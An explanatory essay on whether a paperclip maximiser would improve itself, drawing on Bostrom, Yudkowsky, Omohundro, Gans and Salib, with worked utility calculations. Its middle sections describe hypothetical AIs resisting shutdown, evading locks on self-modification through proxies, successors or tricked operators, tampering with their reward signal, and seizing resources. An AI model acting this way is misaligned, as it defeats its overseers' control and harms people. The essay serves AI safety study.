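# Must a paperclip maximiser improve itself? Utility functions, self-improvement and other routes to catastrophe

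## What it means to maximise paperclips and to improve oneself

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary artificial agent whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in existence. Philosophers and AI safety researchers use it to show how a very capable machine could destroy humanity without malice, for the sake of something trivial. Many versions of the story add a step in which the agent first makes itself more intelligent, over and over, until nobody can stop it. The claim that a maximiser would improve itself needs a separate argument, although people often treat self-improvement as part of what maximising means.

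### Where the example comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, used the paperclip example twice in his paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Both times the agent is a superintelligence, his word for an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that such a mind could have "something completely arbitrary" as its sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he imagined a well-meaning team of programmers making a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, which leads it to turn first the whole earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

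The agent in this story is superintelligent from the start. In the same paper, Bostrom held that superintelligence would lead to more advanced superintelligence, but he listed that as a separate point, and neither paperclip passage relies on it. The 2003 catastrophe requires a very powerful agent with a bad goal, whether or not the agent made itself powerful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes he was the first to use the paperclip example, on a mailing list, though he allows that it could have been Bostrom. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript, he explains that he was answering someone who thought that whatever smarter beings went on to create would be worthwhile. He worried that an AI would end up with a more or less random goal, best satisfied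 by some tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. He regards the factory story as a distortion, since no serious laboratory would tell its AI to make paperclips. He thinks the hard part is getting any chosen goal into a machine and keeping it there. Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, renamed the agent to make this reading clear.

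The two versions differ in how the machine gets its goal. Once it has the goal, it faces the same choices in both, so the case for or against self-improvement is also the same.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis addresses a more basic objection, that nothing so clever would care about paperclips. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a visitor from another dimension who offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We would work out how to make a great many, and we would keep harvesting food and doing research because both help us do so. An agent that valued the clips for themselves could reason just as well as we would when making them for the money.

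### Utility, expected utility and the maximiser

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the agent's utility as the sum of the seconds that each paperclip lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One clip that lasts a year therefore counts as much as 365 clips that last a day each, and the agent has reason to protect its clips as well as make them.

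Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so the agent needs a way to compare gambles. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that every clip lasts equally long and the agent has one day. It can run its old machine and make 1,000 clips for certain, or try new tooling that has an even chance of making 2,400 clips or none. The old machine has an expected utility of 1,000, and the new tooling has 0.5 × 2,400 = 1,200.

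A maximiser picks the available action with the highest expected utility, so here it tries the new tooling. A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set standard, so it could take either action if that standard were 900. A maximiser need not be brilliant or think of everything. Yudkowsky requires only that, between two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always prefer the one it expects to lead to more clips.

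The paperclip maximiser is an idealisation, useful because one can work out what it would do. Real systems may not have a single explicit goal. Yudkowsky points out in the MIRI transcript that natural selection "trained" humans only to spread their genes, but produced creatures with hundreds of little goals and no explicit goal of spreading genes. He expects current methods of training AI to have a similar result.

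The danger in Bostrom's version comes from an underspecified objective, a goal that leaves out things its makers care about, so that harmful outcomes can score well. The utility function itself has no gaps, since it assigns a number to every possible world, including those without people. If an empty world holds one more paperclip than an inhabited one, it scores higher. Worthier goals have the same problem. Multicore and colleagues give the example of an AI that pursues the goal of eliminating cancer by vaporising all humans. A goal can also be tied to the wrong thing. If the agent is scored on the reading of a clip counter, it may do best by signal tampering, which means changing the measurement instead of the thing it was meant to measure.

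### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Discussions of paperclips are full of the word "unbounded", and it covers three separate things.

A paperclip maximiser's utility function can have an upper limit. If utility is simply the number of clips, there is no limit. If *n* clips score *n* / (*n* + 1,000), then a thousand clips score 0.5, a million score about 0.999, and no number of clips scores 1. More clips are still always better, but the ceiling changes how the agent gambles. Suppose the old machine is certain to make 1,000 clips, while new tooling has a one-in-two chance of making 2,400 and otherwise makes none. An agent that simply counts clips would choose the new tooling, which makes 1,200 on average. Under the bounded function, the old machine has an expected utility of 0.5 and the new tooling has half of 2,400 / 3,400, or about 0.35, so the agent stays with the old machine.

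"Unbounded" can also describe a goal's reach in space and time. One goal that Bostrom imagined in 2012 is to maximise the total number of paperclips in the agent's future lightcone, the region that a signal sent from here and now could ever reach. Maximising the number of clips in one warehouse on Friday evening puts no mathematical ceiling on utility, but it is limited to one place and date. An open-ended goal is one for which more of the quantity is always better, with no amount, place or date at which it is complete.

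An agent whose goal concerns only one region can still have reason to act outside it. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space. It could still seek matter from far outside that volume, both to build computers that calculate better ways to use the volume and to keep strengthening the defences around it.

Finally, even a modest goal can lead to endless work. Bostrom gives an example in a footnote about an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. Its utility is bounded, at 1 if 32 proper clips exist and 0 if they do not. Having made the clips, the agent is 99 per cent sure that they meet the specification, so its expected utility is 0.99. Inspecting them and replacing any faulty ones might raise that to 0.999, and a second inspection might raise it to 0.9999. The gains shrink tenfold each time but never reach zero. As long as inspections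 use up nothing the agent cares about and it has no better option, another inspection always has higher expected utility than stopping, and so does gathering the resources to carry it out.

Suppose that each inspection lowers the agent's utility by 0.001. The first inspection is worth it because it adds 0.009, but the second would add only 0.0009, so the agent stops after one. It stops because of the loss from inspecting, since a ceiling on utility could not produce this result by itself.

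Yudkowsky's strawberry problem extends the point to self-improvement. The task is to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate, which would require new biotechnology but has an obvious end. In the MIRI transcript, he argues that an agent trying to make success as certain as possible might still find it convenient to prevent anyone from shutting it down, surround the strawberries with fortresses, and build superintelligences of its own to help.

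### Five forms of self-improvement

Self-improvement, in the broad sense needed here, is any change by which an agent becomes or creates something better at reaching its goal. At least five different things fit this definition.

- Learning. The agent gains knowledge or skill through a procedure that it leaves as it is. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned from games against itself and became superhuman, as Yudkowsky notes, without understanding itself or redesigning itself in any deep way.
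- Faster or additional hardware. The same program runs on better chips, or on more of them.
- Rewriting or retraining itself. The agent changes its own code or its own trained parameters. The border with learning is thin, because training altered AlphaZero's parameters too. But AlphaZero's programmers set that training up, whereas an agent that retrains itself does so as a step in its own plan.
- Building a successor, a more capable system that the agent creates or turns into. The original may carry on beside it, hand over to it, or lose control of it.
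- Running copies. Bostrom observed in 2003 that once someone has built the first artificial mind, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it on.

An agent that rents more servers still has the same goal afterwards, but one that rewrites itself or builds a successor might create something powerful with a different goal. That would be a disaster by the agent's present standards. The agent's reason to keep its final goal unchanged, in itself and in its successors, is called goal preservation.

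These forms of self-improvement also differ in whether they can be recursive, meaning that each improved version is better at making the next improvement. Rewriting one's own code and building a successor are the clearest candidates, since a better programmer can write a better programmer. Learning can be recursive if the agent learns how to learn or how to do AI research, but a program that gets better at Go does not thereby get better at designing Go programs. Faster hardware leads to recursive improvement only if the agent uses the extra speed to design the next chips or software. Copying alone is not recursive, because the copies are no better at engineering than the original, though a thousand of them could finish the research for a rewrite much sooner than one.

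A recursive process doesn't have to run away, either. If the first round improves an agent by 10 percentage points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. In the runaway case, called an intelligence explosion, the rounds keep producing substantial gains and the agent ends far above human level. Multicore and colleagues state without qualification that a paperclip maximiser would undergo an intelligence explosion, but later grant that a paperclip catastrophe could happen without one, if an early general AI in a heavily automated society took control by some fairly narrow trick.

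### When maximising leads to self-improvement

No paperclip utility function contains a term for intelligence. If the agent improves itself, it does so as an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have argued that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental goals, including self-improvement. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky expresses the intuition in the MIRI transcript when he says that a very smart system that nobody controls will improve itself, "because why wouldn't it?"

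A paperclip maximiser wouldn't improve itself if something else led to more paperclips. It picks the best action available, so it must improve itself only if some form of self-improvement is available and has a higher expected utility than anything else it could do. The alternatives include ordinary activities. In LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an older account of the example, a maximiser of roughly human ability might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start manufacturing them. For whole plans, the question is whether an optimal policy, meaning a complete plan of action that no other plan beats in expected utility, includes self-improvement, and if so which form and how much.

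The earlier factory example shows how easily the case for self-improvement can change. Suppose the agent that simply counts clips repeats its choice every day, and the new tooling brings in 1,200 clips a day on average. A third option is to spend the first day rewriting its planning software, making no clips that day and 1,300 on every day after that. If the goal covers only clips made by the end of the first day, the rewrite is worthless. Over 13 days both plans produce 15,600 clips, and from the fourteenth day the rewrite stays ahead. But if the rewrite also carries a one-in-ten chance of scrambling the agent's goal, after which the agent makes no clips at all, average output after the first day falls to 1,170 clips a day, and the rewrite never catches up, however long the agent runs.

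## Omohundro and Bostrom: why a maximiser would improve itself

The best-known argument that an AI would improve itself is in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argued that a robot built only to play chess could be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. It would resist being switched off, break into other machines, copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, even if nobody had programmed it to do so. Each of these steps would help it play more chess or better chess. The first such step Omohundro examines is self-improvement.

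Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, by which he means that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that most people have no drive to fill out a tax return, even though doing so keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with many of their goals. An agent might likewise improve itself because that serves its goals, without having any urge to do so.

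### The argument from lasting changes

Omohundro's reasoning has five premises:

1. The system has a goal and acts to reach it. For Omohundro this is part of what makes something an AI, and he applies the argument equally to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms.
2. The system can look ahead. It predicts what its actions will lead to and picks the ones it expects to serve its goal best.
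3. Its possible actions include changing its own software or hardware.
4. Some of those changes would make it better at reaching its goal. His examples are more efficient algorithms, more compressed representations and better learning techniques.
5. The changes last, so their benefits accumulate over the system's whole future.

He concludes that almost all AIs will be strongly motivated to find and make such changes. If a system doesn't understand itself well enough to find them, it will be motivated to study itself first.

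The argument depends mostly on the premise that changes last. A good move helps the robot in one game, but a better search algorithm helps it in every later game. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) says that a system which makes its algorithms more efficient will have "better performance forever". Suppose that a rewrite raises the robot's chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent. Over ten games, it brings an average of a tenth of an extra win, which hardly justifies the work. Over a million games, it brings 10,000 extra wins. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) adds that the system spends resources on such an improvement only once, so it gains more the sooner it makes the change.

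A bad change lasts as long as a good one. If the robot breaks itself, it can't play any more chess, and if it garbles the description of its goal, its later versions will work towards something else. Omohundro therefore expects these systems to analyse changes at length before making them. He also expects them to write out their goals explicitly, because a goal buried in a complicated program's structure would probably not survive later rewrites. He thinks that once a system has found a reliable way to make a change, it will go to great lengths to make it. However, Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks the danger to their goals would deter most AIs from improving themselves.

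These premises give the robot a reason to improve itself, but they don't show how strong that reason is. To conclude that almost all AIs will seek such changes, and not just that some changes would help, Omohundro needs the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks in almost every case. He thinks they do mainly because the future is long.

### Why locks and prohibitions might not hold

One could try to stop the robot from modifying itself by locking up its hardware and giving it no access to its own code. Omohundro replies that an intelligent system will look for ways around these barriers. It might alter the software environment it runs in, or persuade or trick a human operator into making the change. He expects an arms race of measures and countermeasures.

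Suppose its makers instead give the robot an aversion to changing its own code. The changes would still help it play better chess, so it has reason to get their benefits in ways that don't trigger the aversion. Omohundro suggests that the robot could build a separate, improved version of itself, put the new algorithms into an outside assistant that it calls on when needed, hire somebody to do the work, or add a layer of software on top of its own code and reprogram only that layer.

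A proxy doesn't need to share the robot's goal, either. If the robot has a lot of sorting to do, it might build a helper whose utility function concerns only better sorting algorithms. It would have to choose that function carefully so that the helper's work still served the robot's goal of playing chess.

The proxies show that banning one form of self-improvement leaves the others open, but not that every barrier fails. Omohundro words his claim more carefully than that, saying that a system will go to great lengths "if the payoff is great enough", and that it can get round internal restrictions unless they are formulated extremely carefully. A barrier therefore makes improvement harder, and if it is hard enough, the attempt can be a poor use of the robot's time. In the talk he goes further and calls it a hopeless task to keep such systems from improving themselves. His evidence includes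 the eight billion dollars that people spend on self-improvement, but that spending reflects what humans want and is weak evidence of what a chess robot would find worthwhile.

### Bostrom's version and its exceptions

Bostrom makes a weaker claim than Omohundro. In 2012, he defined an instrumental goal as convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue such goals. He counts cognitive enhancement as one of them because improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to lead to better decisions, but he spends most of his discussion of it on the exceptions.

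Some improvements are of little use to the agent that makes them. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 60 per cent both to rain tomorrow and to no rain tomorrow. It would think 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker could sell it both tickets for £1.20, and it would get back £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers use bets like these, known as Dutch books, to show that beliefs ought to obey the rules of probability. Bostrom observes that an agent which never meets such a bookmaker, or which refuses all bets, has little to lose by leaving its beliefs slightly incoherent, and saves the effort of correcting them.

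Information can be useless in the same way. In formal models, the value of information is the expected utility of the best decision made with it, minus that of the best decision made without it. In the earlier choice between the old machine and the new tooling, the agent tries the tooling and expects 1,200 clips. If it could learn beforehand whether the tooling works, it would make 2,400 clips when it does and use the old machine to make 1,000 when it doesn't, for an average of 1,700. The information is worth 500 clips, so the agent should not give up 600 clips to run a test. If the tooling could make 900 clips at most, the information would be worth nothing, because the agent would stay with the old machine whatever it learned.

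Costs can also tip the balance towards less intelligence. Thinking and learning take time and effort, and what an agent knows takes up storage. Bostrom's example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good, and digests part of its own brain. (He adds that one can observe something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need to be clever itself. A paperclip maximiser that can hire good engineers might do better to pay them than to spend a year becoming an engineer. This exception weakens the case for improving one's own mind more than the case for self-improvement in the broad sense used here, which includes building a better system to do the work. However, if the advisers already exist, the agent doesn't need to improve its own mind or build a better system.

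Another exception is an agent whose final goal involves not knowing certain facts. An agent might also gain from ignorance or limited ability because of how others respond to it. For instance, a steel supplier might sign a contract only with a buyer too simple to find the loopholes, and a maximiser that wanted the steel would then have a reason to stay simple.

After these exceptions, Bostrom describes a special case in which a rational agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement. This is when its final goals are "fairly unbounded" and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. It could then gain a decisive advantage and shape the future of life on Earth, and of whatever resources it can reach in space, according to its preferences. The scope of its goals matters because an agent that wants as many clips as possible in one warehouse by Friday would have little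 use for resources in space. Being first also matters, because rivals may already hold the accessible resources by the time a later agent arrives, and Bostrom notes that it may then have nothing left to colonise.

The paperclip maximiser of the usual story fits this special case well, since its goal is open-ended and it has no equals. Most agents that anyone could build would not fit. Several agents might be in a position to become the first superintelligence, but a maximiser running a factory in a world that already has a superintelligence is not, even with the same utility function.

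### The break-even point

Whether self-improvement leads to more clips depends heavily on the time available, as a simple calculation shows. A factory makes 1,000 clips a day, and the agent that runs it has *T* days left in which clips count. The agent can stop production for *d* days to improve itself, after which the factory makes *m* times as many clips a day.

If it carries on as it is, it makes 1,000*T* clips. If it improves itself, it makes 1,000*m*(*T* − *d*), because it has only *T* − *d* days left to produce. The improvement pays when *m*(*T* − *d*) is greater than *T*, which is the same as

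*T* > *dm* / (*m* − 1).

With *m* = 2 and *d* = 100, the agent needs more than 200 days to make more clips by improving itself first. At exactly 200 days, both plans make 200,000 clips. Improving first makes 50,000 fewer clips at 150 days and 100,000 more at 300 days.

If the same 100 days of lost production raise output by only 10 per cent, the agent needs more than 1,100 days in total to come out ahead. A larger improvement shortens this time, but even one that multiplied output by a million would need slightly more than 100 days. The agent makes nothing until it has finished the improvement, so no increase in intelligence helps if its deadline falls before then.

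The agent comes out ahead sooner if it loses less production while improving itself. If it can keep the factory at half output during the 100 days, doubling its output puts it ahead after 150 days instead of 200. If a proxy does all the work and production never slows, the agent comes out ahead as soon as the improvement is ready. The wait is longer if the improvement might fail. If the work has only an even chance of doubling output and otherwise changes nothing, the average multiplier is 1.5, and the agent needs more than 300 days to come out ahead on average.

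Now suppose that each day's clips count for 1 per cent less than the previous day's, instead of all clips counting equally. After 100 days, a clip counts for about 0.37 of what it counts for now. The improved factory makes twice as many, so its total future output is worth about 0.73 times that of the unimproved factory, even if both run for ever. An agent with this utility function would never make the improvement. A constant 1 per cent chance each day that somebody destroys the factory gives the same result, unless the improvement also helps the agent to defend it. Bostrom likewise gives a very high discount rate, meaning a strong preference for earlier gains, as one reason why even a superintelligence without rivals might leave some technology undeveloped.

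By emphasising the long future, Omohundro in effect assumes that *T* is very large. In Bostrom's special case, *T* could be billions of years and *m* could be enormous, because the agent could gain most of what it can reach in space, so a delay of 100 days would matter very little.

### Where repeated improvement stops

A single improvement that pays off doesn't show that the agent would go on improving itself. Suppose that every round takes 100 days and stops production, and that each adds half as much as the one before. The first round raises output from 1,000 to 2,000 clips a day, the second adds 500 and the third adds 250. However many rounds the agent completes, it never reaches 3,000 clips a day. With 1,000 days in all, it faces these choices:

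| Rounds of improvement | Clips a day afterwards | Days left for production | Total clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 900 | 1,800,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 800 | 2,000,000 |
| 3 | 2,750 | 700 | 1,925,000 |
| 4 | 2,875 | 600 | 1,725,000 |

The agent should stop after two rounds. A third would raise output by only a tenth, so the agent would need more than 1,100 days to make up for the 100 days of lost production, and it has only 800 left. Its goal is still open-ended, in that more clips are always better within the time allowed, but another round would mean fewer clips.

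More time adds surprisingly few rounds. An agent with a hundred years, or 36,500 days, should stop after seven, and one with two hundred years should stop after eight. With no final day, the agent has no best plan to choose. Every further round eventually makes up for the time it takes, so the agent always has a reason for one more, but if it always acts on that reason it never makes a clip.

The result changes if the returns don't diminish. Suppose that every 100 days of self-improvement doubles output. With 1,000 days, the agent should spend the first 800 improving itself and make all its clips in the last 200, for a total of 51.2 million. Much as in the usual story, this agent postpones its actual goal for most of its life to become more capable.

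Shorter rounds can also keep the process going. In the earlier case, each round adds half as much as the last. If each round also takes half as long (100 days, then 50, then 25), an agent with 1,000 days gains from every further round, and all of them together take less than 200 days. Its output still never reaches 3,000 clips a day. An agent can therefore have a reason to keep improving itself without ever becoming very powerful. Bostrom similarly argues that a superintelligence might keep acquiring resources indefinitely despite steeply declining returns, because getting more would keep becoming easier.

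Nobody can infer the actual returns to self-improvement from a utility function. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* suggests that returns diminish at each level of a system, from its hardware to its learning methods, but that gains at different levels could multiply one another across some 30 sublevels. If each sublevel improved by just 10 per cent and the gains multiplied, the total improvement would be a factor of about 17. A system could therefore have diminishing returns in every part and still make a large overall gain, though the gain in this example is finite.

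Omohundro offers a more general principle for finding the stopping point. He argues that a rational system will divide its resources among its parts so that a small addition to any part would raise expected utility by the same amount. If one part would benefit more than the rest, the system should shift resources towards it. He applies this to questions such as how much storage to give to memories, but it also applies to the choice between improving the agent's planning software and repairing the wire-cutting machine. A maximiser should repair the machine when another day spent on it would add more clips than another day spent on the software.

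### Agents that would not improve themselves

The simplest exception is an agent with no means of changing itself. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University project's website, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its makers gave it, which consists of moves on a board. More computing power would let the program search further among those moves, but would never lead it to consider breaking into another computer.

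That is right about an ordinary chess program, which can play very well without any view of the world outside the game. But Omohundro assumes that his robot predicts the effects of its actions in the world and can act on its own software. It is hard to remove the means of self-modification from agents of that kind. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) note in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent which is part of its environment and has versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, can in principle modify itself. They treat the question of whether it will want to separately. To be an exception, an agent would also have to be unable to build or hire a proxy, or never consider doing so.

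LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible, and Bostrom remarks that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Such an agent might first plan carefully to make sure that nobody repaired it afterwards, but it would still maximise its utility by getting worse at nearly everything. Nobody is likely to build one on purpose, but the example shows that no rule of rational choice makes intelligence worth having for every possible goal.

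The LessWrong Wiki suggests that if two agents have the same goal, the less capable one might decide to destroy itself so that the stronger could take control. Suppose both want as many clips as possible, whoever makes them, and steel is limited. The weaker agent makes 1,000 clips from a tonne of steel and the stronger makes 3,000. Every tonne the weaker agent uses means 2,000 fewer clips, so it should hand over its steel, along with its computers if the stronger agent could make better use of them. It could try to catch up by improving itself, but that would use up resources to produce an ability the stronger agent already has.

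Omohundro allows for something close to this. He grants, crediting an anonymous referee, that a system may raise its expected utility by giving resources to another agent, even though this leaves it less computing power for acting rationally. This can happen if the system's utility includes the other agent's welfare and its own loss is small enough. The exception doesn't require a strange goal like wanting to be stupid, since it would cover an ordinary paperclip maximiser that met another one better at making paperclips.

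Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the argument to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can play better by improving your algorithms, then you should try to improve them. This is much easier to defend than the claim that almost all AIs will want to improve themselves, but it holds only if nothing else would improve your chess more for the same resources. A paperclip maximiser has a strong reason to improve itself if it has a long future, the resources to make an improvement that keeps its goal intact, and no better use for those resources. Being a maximiser does not guarantee any of these conditions. How often they would hold for advanced AI depends on technology and circumstances.

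## Gans and Salib: why a maximiser might refuse to build something stronger

People hesitate to build a machine cleverer than themselves because they might give it the wrong goal and then be unable to stop it. An AI that could build a more capable successor would be in the same position. If the successor had a goal other than making paperclips, it could take its maker's factory and steel, and the maker would be too weak to take them back.

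An AI is aligned with its maker if it pursues the goals its maker wants it to. The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* argues that if alignment is hard, an AI can't guarantee that a better version of itself would keep its goal, so no capable AI would willingly create one. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, have developed more careful versions of this argument. Both accept that an AI might be able to build something stronger, but argue that it could still have good reason not to.

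### An economy in which the strong take from the weak

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017; published in *AI & Society* in 2026) uses the "jungle" model of the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, in which anyone can take everything a weaker person owns. The taker loses nothing by doing so, and the weak can't band together. Most economic models instead assume that people trade because both sides gain. Gans ranks people by strength, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and gives each of them some resources. He then adds one AI, which owns nothing and whose goal is to make paperclips.

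Gans's Proposition 1 covers the familiar story in which the AI ends up with everything. This happens if the AI is stronger than every human and could still make more clips with extra resources even when it held nearly all of them. The second condition matters because a paperclip AI that can use only steel has no reason to take anybody's wheat. Gans therefore lets the AI spend resources on finding ways to make clips from other materials, which it does until another unit spent on research would bring in less than one unit of usable material.

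The AI must also acquire its strength somehow. In Proposition 2 it starts with none and has to pay for it, and each further step up the ranking costs at least as much as the last. Let *f*(*s*) be what the person at strength *s* owns, and *c*(*s*) the total cost of reaching that strength. The AI gains by going further as long as *f*(*s*) is greater than *c*′(*s*), the cost of the next small step. If that holds all the way up, the AI goes on until it can take from everyone. (Gans offers a second sufficient condition, but any case that meets it also meets this one.)

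Suppose that people own 100 units between them, spread evenly, and that the AI must spend 40*s*² units to overpower the weakest share *s* of them. Overpowering even the strongest one per cent gains it 1 unit and uses only about 0.8, so the AI takes all 100 units and has 60 left after its spending. If it must spend twice as much, or 80*s*², the AI does best to stop after overpowering the weakest 62.5 per cent. It takes 62.5 units, spends half of them and keeps 31.25. Overpowering everyone would leave it with only 20, so the strongest 37.5 per cent keep what they own.

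Gans adds that the process can start only if the AI can get something from the very weakest without spending any resources. It then has to take enough from the weak to gain power over the strong. He notes that philosophers usually imagine the AI getting its first resources by persuading people or trading with them.

### The helper that the AI leaves switched off

So far the AI can simply buy power. Gans then makes two assumptions about how an AI would become more capable in practice:

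- A1: an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals.
- A2: gaining power requires capabilities for accumulating power.

He defends the first assumption by pointing to specialisation, an idea he traces to Charles Babbage. A paperclip AI could study how to turn wood into usable metal, but an AI built for that purpose would learn faster and get further. Together, the assumptions mean that a paperclip AI that seeks power has to switch on another AI that specialises in gaining it.

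Proposition 3 is that the paperclip AI won't switch the specialist on. The specialist maximises its own power and uses everything it acquires to get more. The paperclip AI has no power of its own, so the specialist can take its resources too. The paperclip AI therefore makes clips only if it leaves the specialist off.

The paperclip AI will switch on an AI that specialises in research, because a researcher has no power to take anything and so the paperclip AI can always withhold resources from it. The researcher won't switch on a power specialist either, because the specialist would take the researcher's resources. Gans's AI therefore improves itself in the broad sense, by employing researchers who make its factory better, but it never gains the means to seize anybody's property. It has to get its resources by voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence can't leave humans worse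 off. That goes a little too far even within the argument, since an AI that buys a lot of steel raises the price for everyone else.

Gans argues that the paperclip AI couldn't solve this problem by telling the specialist to gain power, hand over the proceeds and then stop. The specialist would be like an AI in one of Bostrom's examples, which aims to make a million paperclips and can never be quite sure that it has finished. Because it couldn't undo switching itself off, the specialist would have reason to stay on and keep accumulating power as long as there was some chance that its owner would need it again or need more power. That would use resources that the paperclip AI would rather turn into clips.

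### How much rests on A1 and A2

A1 rules out most of the ways an AI might improve itself. AlphaZero became superhuman by learning from its own games, without employing another agent. An AI that moves its program to faster chips doesn't need another agent either.

Specialisation is a good reason to think a specialist would need fewer resources to gain power, but A1 requires that nobody else can gain it at all. If the paperclip AI can gain power without a specialist, it may still overpower people. Suppose that in the earlier example gaining power takes 40*s*² units with a specialist and 80*s*² without one. The AI leaves the specialist off because switching it on is too risky, so it uses the second method, overpowers 62.5 per cent of people, and still ends up 31.25 units ahead.

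A2 requires a clear distinction between research and power, even though it sounds true by definition. Gans counts an AI that turns wood into metal as doing research, and one that attacks buildings and pulls them down for their metal as using power. But he also counts clever trading as a way of gaining power over resources, and much of trading is research into what people will accept. If a researcher's discoveries can be used to take things, the paperclip AI could grow powerful without switching on a power specialist.

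Gans also compares certain ruin with a safe alternative. An AI that humans are about to shut down has no such alternative, because leaving the specialist switched off would also mean no more clips. If the specialist might turn against its owner but is not certain to, the owner has to weigh the odds.

Gans acknowledges the weakness of A1. He describes an integrated AI that learns and changes but can commit itself to its original goal, though he can't tell whether such an AI is possible. If it is, Proposition 2 applies again, and the AI takes everything whenever the costs allow. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a column for economists, Gans (2018) adds that the pessimistic outcome could return if AIs can "just do it" or can solve the control problem with perfect confidence. He thinks the greater danger is a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

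### Salib and the AI's own alignment problem

Salib calls Gans's paper excellent but thinks its assumptions are too strong. He wants an argument that also covers an AI that rewrites its own code and one that might eventually learn to align its successors.

He begins with the usual reasons for thinking that AI threatens humans. A capable AI could have almost any goal, almost any goal gives it reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and nobody knows how to make sure that it gets the intended goal. None of this depends on its maker being human. (When Salib writes that an AI would fear its successor, he means only that it would act as though it did.)

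A paperclip AI might, for example, build a stronger AI to collect steel, and then find it dismantling the computers that the paperclip AI runs on. Giving the stronger AI a copy of the paperclip goal could avoid that, but the two would compete for steel if the goal credits each AI only for the clips it makes itself. Suppose the old AI makes 1,000 clips a day and the new one could make 2,000 from the same steel. If the new AI took the steel, total output would double, but the old AI would make no clips and get no credit for the new one's.

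Salib expects most trained AIs to have self-regarding goals like this. An AI rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little about how to make one, so the developer rewards it for the clips it makes itself. The classic paperclip maximiser values every clip, whoever makes it, and Salib grants that two AIs with that goal would have no conflict.

Salib's next argument applies even if the old and new AIs share a reward function, the rule that scores an AI's behaviour during training. An AI can learn to pursue something that only correlated with reward in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. It needed one key for each chest and was rewarded only for opening chests. The training worlds always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key worked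 well. When the researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Salib applies this to paperclips. Suppose that during training an AI got its reward by bending metal into clips, and came to value the bending. It now uses the same reward function to train a successor. The successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is much faster, earns large rewards for it, and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips than its predecessor did, so it is an improvement by the original developers' standard, but a disaster by the old AI's, because it uses up metal that could have been bent. The old AI might try to destroy the successor, and the successor, expecting this, might attack first.

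The risk is hard to avoid because an AI builds a successor to find better methods, and each new method gives the successor something new to value. Salib also argues that misgeneralised goals are easier to learn than the intended ones. Many different goals earn reward in training, so an AI is likely to find one of the unintended ones first and build on it. Concrete goals are also easier to plan with. It is much easier to decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food than about how many descendants one will have. Developers also discard AIs that visibly pursue the reward signal itself.

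The old AI can't simply copy its goal of bending into the successor. It may have access to the code of its reward function, but the goal it actually learned is spread across billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to read.

This reasoning is strongest for AIs built by current training methods and weakest for the idealised maximiser, which has an explicit utility function. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to write out their goals for this reason. A short, exact goal may also be easier to pass on than a complicated one, so the barrier may be lower for AIs with simple goals. An AI that wanted only paperclips might be able to check its successor's goal and go ahead, while one that cared about human welfare in all its detail would have to hold back. The successor would also have to identify paperclips correctly in whatever new picture of the world it forms, so copying a written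 goal isn't enough. Whether an agent can prove that a cleverer successor will act on the goal as intended is a separate mathematical problem.

### Copies, faster hardware and small steps

An AI could avoid training and run a million exact copies of itself. Each copy would have the same goal, so none should drift towards casting. Salib has two answers. If the goal refers to the AI itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", every copy wants to do the bending itself, and the AI has created a million competitors. Even if the copies want the same thing, a large group can behave in ways that none of its members wants, as corporations and governments do.

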